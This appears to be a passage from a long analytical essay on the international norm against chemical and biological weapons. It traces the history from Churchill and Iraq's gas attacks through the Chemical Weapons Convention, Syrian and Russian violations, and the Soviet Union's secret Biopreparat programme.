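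Two British episodes support this. In June 1940, when a German invasion seemed close, the head of the army proposed spraying gas on the landing beaches. One of his generals objected in an internal paper that such a break with British principles would make some people wonder whether it mattered which side won. Churchill had no such doubts, and Britain prepared to use gas against an invasion. In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, he asked his military chiefs to study gas attacks on Germany "in cold blood". They advised that gas would not be decisive and that Germany would retaliate. Churchill gave way, complaining that he could not "make head against the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

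Sagan remarks that fear of retaliation and the availability of weapons that commanders thought more effective reinforced the norm against chemical weapons at critical moments. July 1944 fits this account well, since the chiefs could already burn German cities with incendiary bombs and feared retaliation against their own. Norms had helped make gas an unfamiliar weapon that few officers wanted, but stopping a prime minister who wanted to use it also took the fear of retaliation and the alternative of incendiaries.

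### Iraq's use of gas

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 and began using chemical weapons on a large scale in 1983. It later told United Nations inspectors that it had used about 1,800 tonnes of mustard gas, 140 tonnes of tabun and more than 600 tonnes of sarin, another nerve agent. It also gassed Kurds in its own territory. On 16 March 1988, Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja, which Iranian troops had just entered, and killed about 3,200 to 5,000 people, most of them civilians.

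UN investigators confirmed in 1984 that chemical weapons had been used against Iranian troops, and in 1986 the Security Council named Iraq as responsible but imposed no penalty. The United States, the Soviet Union and France preferred an Iraqi victory to an Iranian one. A group of Western governments did begin coordinating controls on chemical exports in 1985, since Iraq had bought many of the ingredients for its weapons from European companies. Gas helped Iraq win back territory in 1988 and frightened Iran, which accepted a ceasefire that summer.

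Iraq denied using gas until the last year of its war with Iran. It then said that it supported the general rule against gas but had a right to defend its territory. In July 1988 its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told Western critics, "You are living on a civilized continent." Unlike Germany in 1915 and Senator Reed in 1926, Iraq did not argue that gas was no worse than other weapons, and Price and Tannenwald conclude from this that the taboo had grown stronger.

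That fairly describes what governments could say in public, but neither the norm nor the governments that professed it protected the Iranians. Price regards the weak response as typical of how the world had treated the use of gas outside the industrialised countries. Iran's lack of friends may have mattered as much, since the same governments would probably have protested loudly if Iran had gassed Iraqis.

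Price also argues that a norm can survive violations, depending on how the violator justifies them and how others respond. In this case, the main response came after the war, when governments finished a treaty banning possession of chemical weapons. They also had selfish reasons, because Iraq had shown that a middling power could make nerve gas and benefit from using it.

### Why the largest holders agreed to disarm

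Talks on a wider ban had begun in the late 1960s, partly because the United States was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Nonproliferation eLearning describes this as systematic use of chemical weapons. The American government said that neither counted as chemical warfare. Consistent with that position, Price lists Vietnam among the wars without chemical weapons, but notes the dispute. Negotiators soon moved biological weapons into a separate treaty, which opened for signature in 1972, while the chemical talks dragged on.

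In 1983 Vice-President George H. W. Bush broke tied votes in the Senate in favour of making new nerve-gas weapons. The next year he presented an American draft treaty that would have let inspectors go anywhere at short notice. Many officials in Washington expected the Soviet Union to refuse, but under Mikhail Gorbachev it accepted such inspections in principle in 1987. In June 1990 the two countries agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and reduce their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each.

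The United States still wanted to keep 2 per cent of its stockpile until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined the treaty, and to keep the right to retaliate with such weapons. Other governments objected that this would create a chemical version of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with different rules for powerful states than for everyone else. In May 1991 Bush, by then president, gave up both demands. Giving up retaliation removed the main justification for having a stockpile. Reservations to the Geneva Protocol had preserved that justification for more than sixty years.

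The concession required fairly little sacrifice. American forces had just defeated Iraq without chemical weapons, and Bush had already decided not to use them even if Iraq did. The United States had precise conventional weapons and a nuclear arsenal. Many of its old gas shells were leaking, and in 1985 Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of the stockpile. The Soviet Union was running out of money, and its military writers had started to compare precise conventional weapons to weapons of mass destruction. Both countries also gained from disarming poorer states, for which gas could be what diplomats called the "poor man's atomic bomb".

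At a conference in Paris in January 1989, where 149 governments reaffirmed the Geneva Protocol, several Arab governments asked why they should give up chemical weapons while Israel kept nuclear ones. Price and Tannenwald see this as further evidence of the taboo, because the Arab governments did not defend using gas but argued for banning more kinds of weapon. Those governments may also have been bargaining with the only strategic weapon they had. Egypt has never signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993.

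Self-interest explains most of the superpowers' decision, and there is little sign that their leaders gave up weapons they thought they needed. But a treaty that disarmed everyone else first would have served their interests equally well. The norm's clearest effect was to rule that treaty out, because governments that had been told for decades that gas was illegitimate would not accept an exception for the countries with the largest stockpiles. Bush's retreat resembles the Clinton administration's over the nuclear test ban four years later.

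### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

Negotiators completed the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in 1992, and it took effect on 29 April 1997. Its members promise never, under any circumstances, to develop, make, store, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy those they have. Many industrial chemicals are poisonous, so the treaty defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as medicine, industry or protection against gas, and the type and quantity fit that use. The treaty allows police to use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare.

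The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications to take effect, but not those of the United States or Russia, which together held more than nine-tenths of the chemical weapons that governments eventually declared. Neither had ratified it when Hungary became the sixty-fifth country to do so in October 1996. Finnemore and Sikkink use a treaty's entry into force as a shortcut for judging whether enough states have adopted a norm, which would have been misleading here if both countries had stayed out. The American Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, five days before it took effect, and Russia ratified it that autumn. American chemical companies had lobbied for the treaty, partly because members would have to restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it.

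A new member has 30 days to declare its weapons, where it keeps them and any plants that have made them. It must also report on civilian plants that handle chemicals on the treaty's lists. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks these declarations through routine inspections, sends fact-finding missions after reports of an attack, and can carry out a "challenge inspection" when one member accuses another of cheating (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

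The accused country cannot refuse a challenge inspection, though it may cover equipment or papers unrelated to the accusation. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop one only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within twelve hours. These powers are much stronger than those nuclear inspectors usually have, but by 2023 no government had asked for such an inspection. A challenge that found nothing would embarrass the accuser, and the accused might respond with one of its own.

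Inspectors also watched the destruction of declared weapons. The treaty required destruction in stages, from 1 per cent of a country's most dangerous weapons within three years to all of them within ten. Workers burned the agents in special furnaces or broke them down with other chemicals, and also had to drain or destroy the shells and rockets. Russia, which declared about 40,000 tonnes, received American and European money to build its plants and finished in 2017. Technical trouble and opposition from people who did not want furnaces near their homes delayed the United States, which had about 28,000 tonnes.

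Both countries missed even the extended deadline of 2012, but neither tried to keep a reserve. When the United States destroyed its last sarin-filled rocket on 7 July 2023, the OPCW confirmed that all declared stockpiles were gone. Nonproliferation eLearning puts the total at 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent from eight countries, along with 417,833 munitions and containers. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had still not signed the treaty, and Israel had signed but not ratified it. Inspectors could count only what members had declared, and they already knew that Syria's declaration was incomplete.

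## Syria and Russia under the chemical weapons ban

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in 2013 and let foreign inspectors destroy the weapons it had declared, but it kept others back and went on using gas. Russia once declared the world's largest stockpile, and other governments have accused it of poisoning its enemies and using gas against soldiers in Ukraine. Both countries have denied using chemical weapons. Their denials may show that the norm against these weapons is strong, since nobody defends breaking it, or only that a government can break it and lie about it.

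### From Ghouta to disarmament

Syria stayed outside the CWC for twenty years. It had built its chemical arsenal mainly to deter Israel, which had nuclear weapons. In August 2012, with Syria in civil war, President Obama said that using chemical weapons there would cross a "red line" for the United States. A year later, on 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. American intelligence agencies estimated that more than 1,400 people died, though other counts are lower. United Nations inspectors confirmed that sarin was used but had no mandate to say who had fired the rockets. The United States, Britain and France blamed the government of Bashar al-Assad, which blamed the rebels.

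Obama prepared air strikes, but the British parliament voted against taking part. He then decided to ask Congress for approval, which it seemed likely to refuse. On 9 September a reporter asked the American secretary of state, John Kerry, whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry said Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but wasn't about to. Within hours, Russia proposed that Syria hand over its chemical weapons. Syria agreed, and joined the CWC on 14 September.

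Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*, and foreign ships had carried them out of the country by June 2014. The OPCW states in *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) that all these chemicals and all 27 declared production plants have since been destroyed under its supervision.

The threat of force was probably necessary for this result, since Syria reversed a two-decade policy within weeks of the American preparations. But the planned strikes could not have disarmed Syria, because bombing stored nerve gas risks spreading it. Assad also had reason to think the attack might never come.

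Russia also pressed Assad to disarm, and he could not easily ignore it because Russia armed him and protected him in the Security Council. The disarmament deal suited Russia too, since it kept American aircraft from attacking an ally. Russia's interest in protecting Assad also limited how far it would push him. The Security Council made Syria's disarmament binding, but punishing Syria for cheating required another vote, which Russia could veto.

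The treaty made the agreement practical because it already defined a chemical weapon, set out what a member had to declare and provided trained inspectors. Uzumcu (2024), who headed the OPCW at the time, recalls arguing that his organisation should lead the mission because Syria was now a member like any other with weapons to destroy. He eventually agreed to run it jointly with the UN, and more than thirty countries and the European Union gave money. Assad could also present his decision as joining a treaty that almost every country belonged to, which was less humiliating than giving in to Washington.

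The norm against gas had already influenced the outcome by leading Obama to draw his red line at chemical weapons, although shelling and bombing had killed far more Syrians. But nothing suggests that Assad accepted the norm. He joined the treaty to avoid an attack, and that danger faded once he had.

### Attacks after disarmament

Gas attacks resumed within months. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint UN–OPCW team to identify the attackers, and the team blamed Syria's armed forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015. It also held Syria responsible for releasing sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate, and the team stopped work that November.

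Russia has no veto at the OPCW, where a two-thirds majority can decide. In June 2018 the members voted to give the organisation its own team to identify attackers in Syria. The team's first report covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. As the OPCW recounts in *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), Syrian jets twice dropped sarin bombs, and a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through a hospital roof. The attacks affected at least 106 people.

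By January 2026 the team had identified those responsible in seven cases, including one attack by the Islamic State group. Its standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe". In its fifth report, about a chlorine attack in 2016, the team notes that it cannot assign criminal guilt or make a final finding that a country has broken the treaty. The OPCW leaves that finding to its member states (OPCW, 2026).

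The sarin attacks of 2017 meant that Syria had either hidden some of its stock in 2013 or made more. In July 2020 the OPCW gave Syria 90 days to declare what it still had, and Syria declared nothing. In April 2021 the members suspended its rights to vote and hold office, a penalty they had never imposed before. JURIST's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog* (2021) gives the result as 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Russia and Iran voted against. Fewer than half of the 193 members voted for the suspension.

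L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) called the suspension "largely symbolic", and it did not lead Assad's government to correct its declaration. Military punishment had not clearly worked either. After Khan Shaykhun, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at Shayrat air base, which the jets that bombed Ltamenah had also used. A year later a Syrian helicopter dropped chlorine on Douma, near Damascus, killing 43 people, and the United States bombed Syria again, this time with Britain and France. Reported attacks then became rare, perhaps because of the strikes, but by then Assad was winning the war and had less need of gas.

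### What inspectors found after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new authorities opened the country to inspectors. The OPCW now suspects that more than 100 sites were involved in the weapons programme, besides the 26 Syria had declared. At one site its staff found a chemical warfare agent in buried barrels. At another, near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared before anyone could secure them. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets.

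That August, OPCW inspectors watched Syria destroy 42 empty aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions it had verifiably destroyed since 2014. Of the 26 questions the OPCW had raised about Syria's original declaration, 19 were still open that summer.

The OPCW nevertheless restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026. Abdulghany explains in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that Syria had not met the 2020 conditions, so the members first had to create an exception. In *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), they let the OPCW's Executive Council judge Syria on its progress and declared that this set no precedent. Sixty-seven countries sponsored the final decision, and no council member opposed it.

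A change of regime thus achieved what eleven years of demands had not, as Sagan's domestic politics model would predict. The new leaders may also accept the norm. Raed al-Saleh, the minister who led Syria's delegation to the OPCW's conference in November 2026, had previously attended on behalf of the White Helmets, volunteer rescuers who treated gas victims during the war. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus's Role* (2026), he told the conference that Syria had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents. But the new government wants foreign recognition and aid, and it gives up little by surrendering what remains of a defeated enemy's arsenal. A war that it might lose would be a harder test of whether it accepts the norm.

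### Poisonings and tear gas

In March 2018 someone smeared a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, on Sergei Skripal's front door in Salisbury, England. Skripal was a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain. He and his daughter survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after handling a perfume bottle containing the poison. In August 2020 a similar agent nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. He died in a Russian prison in 2024, and Britain says it is highly likely that Russia killed him with another poison, epibatidine.

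The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* describes Novichoks as a loophole because the CWC's lists did not include them. The omission made Novichoks easier to hide from inspectors but did not make them legal, since the treaty defines chemical weapons by their purpose, and that definition already covered a nerve agent made to kill a defector. In 2019, members including Russia agreed to add Novichoks to the lists.

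Laboratories can identify a poison far more easily than they can show who used it, and different bodies have often made the two kinds of finding.

| Case | What international experts found | Who named the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ghouta, 2013 | Sarin (UN inspectors) | The United States, Britain, France and others blamed Syria |
| Ltamenah, 2017 | Sarin twice, chlorine once (OPCW) | The OPCW's own team blamed Syria |
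| Salisbury, 2018 | The nerve agent that Britain had identified (OPCW) | Britain and its allies blamed Russia |
| Navalny, 2020 | A nerve agent of the Novichok type (OPCW) | Britain, the European Union and others blamed Russia |
| Trenches in Ukraine, 2024–25 | CS tear gas (OPCW) | Ukraine and its allies blamed Russia |

In Ukraine, most of the accusations concern tear gas, which the CWC bans in war. Drones drop gas grenades into trenches, and soldiers who run out to breathe come under fire. The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. In May 2024 the OPCW said that neither side had given enough evidence for its claims.

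That November the OPCW reported that two laboratories had found CS in a grenade and soil from a trench near the village of Illinka. *Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons detects banned gas in samples* (Oliynyk 2024) notes that the OPCW did not try to establish where the gas had come from. Two more reports in 2025 also confirmed the presence of CS. Ukrainska Pravda, a Ukrainian news site, published the second result under the headline *Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons confirms Russia's use of chemical weapons* (Shumilin 2025), although the laboratories had confirmed only that the gas was present.

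In November 2026 Ukraine published its own investigation of the Illinka attack. UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results* reports that investigators traced this type of grenade from a Russian state factory through a military arsenal to units at the front. Ukraine also claims to have documented more than 14,000 attacks with gas munitions. The OPCW confirmed that the investigation had followed its technical standards, but it has not named Russia. The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* reports that thirty-four countries and the European Union have asked the OPCW to identify those responsible.

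Russia denies using banned munitions and says that Ukraine uses them. It also disputes the OPCW's right to investigate. In TASS's *Russia to study OPCW report on alleged detection of toxic substances*, Russian diplomats argue that Ukraine asked only for technical assistance, which does not cover interviewing witnesses, and that Ukraine alone collected the samples. Other evidence weakens the objection about the samples. In December 2023 a Russian marine brigade boasted on Telegram that its drones were dropping tear-gas grenades on Ukrainian positions, and in July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence services concluded that Russia was stepping up its use of chemical weapons.

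### Does denial confirm the norm?

A few weeks after the Ghouta attack, Price argued that it was strengthening the norm against chemical weapons. Both sides in Syria denied using gas, which suggested that neither could admit it and still hope to be accepted as a legitimate government. The public outcry was also much louder than when Iraq gassed Iranians in the 1980s, and no other countries were waiting to follow Syria's example. Price contrasted this with American torture after 2001, which many people thought had made other governments readier to torture.

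Much of the norm against chemical weapons has held up. Syria told the UN in a 2016 letter that it did not need chlorine weapons, and it never claimed a right to use them. Russia has not revived the American argument from the Vietnam War that using tear gas does not count as chemical warfare, although the wording of the Chemical Weapons Convention would now make that argument hard to defend. No government has openly rebuilt a chemical arsenal.

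Assad had good reason to deny the Ghouta attack whatever he thought of gas, because an admission would have invited air strikes and might one day have helped to convict him. His denial shows that he expected other people to object, but to show that the norm restrained him, we would need evidence that he gave something up to keep the denial believable. His forces did use chlorine much more often than sarin after 2013, and chlorine is less deadly but easier to explain away because industry uses it widely. But they had just surrendered most of their sarin, which could also explain why they used chlorine more, and they used what sarin remained in 2017.

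The Salisbury poisoning fits the idea even less. An assassin trying to avoid suspicion would not choose a nerve agent that points to Moscow. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the attack and that Russia intended it partly as a public show of power. If so, Russia was using the horror of poison to frighten other defectors, and its official denial was not really meant to convince them. The marines on Telegram also seem to have felt no shame.

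Denial can also damage the norm when a powerful country supports it. To defend Assad's denials, Russia closed down the UN–OPCW team and accused the OPCW's investigators of political bias. The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) reports that in September 2026, after Assad had fallen, Russia's ambassador told the Security Council that he still had "reasonable doubts" about the findings against Assad's government. At the same meeting, Syria's new envoy described preparations for the first trial over chemical attacks. Russia thus upholds the ban in principle while attacking the investigators who could show that someone had broken it.

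Punishment has also depended on power. Russia has kept its vote, although Syria lost its own. After the Salisbury poisoning, more than twenty countries expelled Russian diplomats, and the United States, Britain and the European Union have imposed sanctions on Russia over chemical weapons, but reports of chemical weapons use in Ukraine have continued.

Russia has faced some consequences at the OPCW. It lost its seat on the Executive Council in 2023, when it fell one vote short of the 66 it needed (TASS, *Russia calls on OPCW member states to support its candidacy*). It has lost every election since, and in November 2026 it received only 46 votes, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia (Interfax-Ukraine, *Russia fails for fourth consecutive time to secure seat*). Russia probably lost many of those votes because it invaded Ukraine, so they are an uncertain measure of anger about chemical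 weapons. In 2023, five years after Salisbury, 65 countries still voted for Russia.

Other countries may be starting to copy these violations. In its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero said the norm was under more pressure than at any time since countries signed the CWC. It cited reports of chemical weapons in Sudan's civil war and asked Sudan to investigate. Britain is one of Russia's main accusers, and the reports from Sudan remain unproven, but the OPCW's director-general also expressed concern in October 2025 about the growing number of allegations worldwide.

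The taboo on chemical weapons may be most likely to erode for milder chemicals. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* warned of this before the war in Ukraine, noting that police are still allowed to use tear gas and that Russia used an incapacitating gas to end a theatre siege in Moscow in 2002, killing at least 125 hostages. Because people regard the ban as settled, they stop discussing such cases, and armies can gradually get used to having these chemicals. The grenades in Ukraine are consistent with that warning. Tear gas attracts less outrage than sarin, and a soldier who has seen police use it may not think of it as a chemical weapon.

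### Gas as a special evil

Gas caused only a small share of the deaths in Syria's war. Bentley (2016) argues in *Syria and the chemical weapons taboo* that politicians used the taboo to pursue their own aims, and that applying it to Syria made the crisis worse. The disarmament deal partly supports her argument. For nine months, Western governments needed Assad's cooperation to remove the chemicals, which gave them a reason not to press for him to leave power. Meanwhile, his air force kept dropping barrels of conventional explosives on cities. This resembles the permissive effect that Tannenwald saw in the Gulf War.

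Price had answered similar criticism from other writers in 2013. He doubted that dying from gas is necessarily worse than dying from a bullet, and he accepted that the taboo makes other weapons seem normal. But he pointed out that 100,000 deaths from conventional weapons had not moved any country to intervene, whereas the use of gas had prompted some action. He argued that anyone who says the focus on gas did harm should show that governments would otherwise have done more for Syrians, and he saw no sign of that. He also thought that if countries could not uphold the ban on gas, the least destructive of the weapons of mass destruction, there was little hope of restraining the others.

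Price goes too far in claiming that no country was considering intervention before the chemical attacks. Turkey, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were already helping to arm the rebels, and Iran was helping Assad. But Price is probably right about the Western powers. Obama had resisted deeper involvement since the war began. When the United States did bomb Assad's forces in 2017 and 2018, it was responding to chemical attacks and did not try to stop his conventional bombing.

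## The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons under a treaty it had signed

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, which are designed to spread disease. A few months earlier, its leaders had approved a large expansion of their programme to make them. Unlike Syria, which joined the chemical weapons treaty under threat of attack, the Soviet Union signed voluntarily. It then violated the treaty for about twenty years.

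### Nixon gives up germ weapons

The United States also had biological weapons, but President Richard Nixon renounced all of them on 25 November 1969, including those meant only to make people ill, and asked for nothing in return. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969), he described their "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and warned of global epidemics. The army had destroyed its stocks by the end of 1972.

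Nixon may well have thought germ warfare wrong, but he gave up only the weapons he could most easily do without. Officials also had practical reasons for giving them up, since they doubted that germs were much use to a country with nuclear weapons and feared that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying in private that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the National Security Council's secret order of the same day, kept chemical weapons for retaliation and exempted the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam.

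The order confined biological research to defence, but it still allowed scientists to study the "offensive aspects" they needed to understand to design protection. This exception is hard to avoid, because a defender has to know what an attacker could do. It also meant that a suspicious foreign government could mistake an American laboratory doing only defensive research for part of a weapons programme.

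### A treaty without inspectors

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons because the talks on chemical weapons were stuck. The Soviet Union opposed the idea at first but accepted it in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. The Geneva Protocol had already banned the use of biological weapons in war. The BWC's members promise never to develop, make, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer them, and to destroy any they have. Medicine needs dangerous microbes, so the treaty permits them in types and quantities that a peaceful or protective purpose justifies.

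The British draft would have banned research on biological weapons as well, but the final text does not. Leitenberg (2014) writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that American and Soviet negotiators also removed on-site checks from the draft, though other historians say the draft never included any. The BWC has no inspectors and no counterpart to the organisation that checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Since 1987, members have been supposed to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks.

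The United States could accept these weaknesses because it had already decided to give up its biological weapons and thought they had little military value. Signing had almost no drawbacks for the Soviet government, whether or not it meant to comply.

### Biopreparat and the deaths at Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. At the end of 1971, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved an expansion of the programme that was meant to bring in the new methods of genetic engineering. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that passed for a civilian branch of the microbiological industry but took its orders from a secret directorate of the Defence Ministry. The country's large and genuine drug industry made the cover believable. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, the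 programme had a higher security classification than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal.

Counting laboratories under the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, the programme had 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Wasil and colleagues put Biopreparat's staff at more than 50,000. A review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the fullest history, puts the staff of all the Soviet programmes at up to 65,000.

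On 2 April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed infected meat sold on the black market, and the KGB, the security service, took away the hospital records. The United States suspected a breach of the treaty and asked for an explanation in 1980, but had no way to check.

Soviet doctors repeated the story about meat on a visit to the United States in 1988. Some American scientists thought it plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon's government to give up biological weapons. In 1992 Meselson was able to take a team to the city. Tissue samples that two local pathologists had hidden showed that victims had inhaled the bacteria. The team then mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most had been in a narrow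 strip downwind of the laboratory. It published these findings in 1994, fifteen years after the deaths.

### Defectors, denials and an admission

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme to British and American officials. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, went to the United States in 1992 and told them more. Both men knew what the laboratories did, but Zilinskas points out that even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know why the leadership wanted the weapons or how it meant to use them. Some of what the public believed was probably wrong. Wasil and colleagues repeat a claim that the Soviet Union prepared germs for intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg found no evidence of this, and the weapons he documents could not have reached any American state except Alaska.

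Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister about the programme as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev denied it existed, though Politburo papers show he knew about it. His generals were lying to him about parts of it, and he was losing control of the country.

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the leak. In 1992, under American pressure, he admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and that it had continued until that March. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers in charge, but they kept their posts. More defectors then reported that work was continuing. In September Russia agreed, in a joint statement with the United States and Britain, to open its military biological laboratories to visitors. Russian negotiators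 dragged out the talks on these visits, and the laboratories were still closed when the talks ended in 1996.

### Why the Soviet Union cheated

Russia still keeps the documents from the original decision secret, so every account of it is partly inference. Historians have drawn several explanations from interviews with people who worked in the programme, those people's memoirs, and Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992.

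Soviet leaders thought the United States was cheating too. The scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had all attended KGB briefings about a secret American programme. When the Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons site in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial.

American agencies had encouraged the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false reports about chemical and biological research. After November 1969 some of these reports, passed through a double agent, claimed that Nixon's renunciation hid a continuing programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of that year. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as writing that the deception may have led to the "massive expansion" of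 Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, after interviews with former officials and senior scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty.

The Central Committee papers don't mention the American deception, but they begin fifteen years after the decision, so the omission proves little. Stronger evidence is that Soviet intelligence never found a place in the United States where such a programme could have been running. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known that the Americans had stopped. Many Soviet scientists and officers probably believed the Americans were cheating, but nobody has shown that the leaders who approved the Soviet programme did.

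The interests of scientists and generals explain more about the programme. Soviet genetics was decades behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected the modern theory of inheritance. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up and knew the armed forces could get it. He supposedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. The quotation may be invented, but most of the former weapons scientists interviewed named him as the person who did most to win support for the programme.

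His military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the programme since the 1950s. Some of Smirnov's colleagues thought the programme was achieving nothing and that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary, and he could now answer them by pointing to genetic engineering. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, disliked military questions and left them to the Defence Ministry, so few people outside the ministry could object. This closely resembles Sagan's account of the Indian bomb, in which a few scientists and politicians did more than any foreign threat to bring about the test.

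The military's reasons for wanting the weapons are harder to reconstruct. Zilinskas suggests that the General Staff may have wanted them to weaken the United States further after a nuclear war, or to offset China's much larger population after the border fighting of 1969. He bases this on conversations with scientists who were repeating what military colleagues had told them. The doubts inside the ministry suggest that their military value was not obvious. Because the weapons were secret, they could not deter anyone and were useful mainly as a surprise.

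The small chance of detection made that surprise possible. A hidden programme also gave the Soviet Union weapons that its main rival, the United States, had given up. In the earlier illustration's terms, p was close to zero, and so was L, the leaders' reluctance to break the rule.

The later papers show that reluctance most clearly. By November 1986 officials were discussing the programme under the name "Special Problems" and proposing to destroy the stockpiles but keep everything else, which would have continued part of the violation. In January 1992, almost twenty years after the treaty was signed, the officers in charge advised Yeltsin to continue the programme. Together with the interviews, this evidence suggests that the institutions were protecting their work under a treaty that they did not regard as binding on them and that gave nobody a way to catch them.

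### What the norm still did

Soviet leaders never claimed a right to biological weapons. To keep their program secret, they funded a civilian cover, hid the work from most of their own officials and gave up any deterrent effect. From 1949 until the 1980s, their propaganda accused the United States of using germs, most famously during the Korean War. Leitenberg calls all of these accusations fabrications, but they would have been pointless if governments had thought germ warfare acceptable. Even inside the secret laboratories, the KGB told scientists that the other side was doing the same, which suggests that someone thought the scientists needed a justification.

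It is less clear how much of this secrecy was due to the treaty, because the Soviet Union had been hiding the programme long before 1972. In 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov said publicly that his country was fully prepared to use gas and germs against an enemy who used them first. The Geneva Protocol allowed such preparations, but the Kremlin's civilian leaders thought he had been badly indiscreet, because they wanted people to believe that only capitalist countries had these weapons. The weapons were therefore stigmatised before the treaty banned possessing them. The Soviet Union would also have had a military reason to hide the programme without any norm, since a weapon meant to surprise an enemy has to be kept secret.

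Exposure led Yeltsin to disown the programme and order it to stop, although he could have defended it as an answer to American nuclear strength. He also wanted Western help, so his order is weak evidence of what he believed. With American and European money, the Biopreparat and agricultural laboratories switched to civilian work and let foreigners in to see it. The military laboratories did not open to foreigners, and the officers who had run the old programme were still in charge of them.

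### What remains disputed

After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia withdrew its admission, and its official position is now that the Soviet Union did only defensive research. In a 2012 election-season essay, Putin wrote that future weapons would use new principles, including "genetic" ones, and his defence minister promised a plan to develop them. Zilinskas finds it hard to imagine a genetic weapon that the BWC would allow, but Putin's essay does not prove that a programme exists.

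In its 1984 compliance report, the United States first accused the Soviet Union of keeping an offensive programme (U.S. State Department, 2020). Since 2021 it has said that Russia has such a programme now. In the April 2025 edition, the U.S. State Department (2025) again examines Russia's record under the BWC, along with those of China, North Korea and Iran. The public versions of these reports contain little evidence that an outsider could check. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes a more cautious view from Leitenberg and Zilinskas in 2012, that Russia may have kept parts of the programme, but that things may also be better than people fear, because nobody outside knows what the three military institutes have done since 1992.

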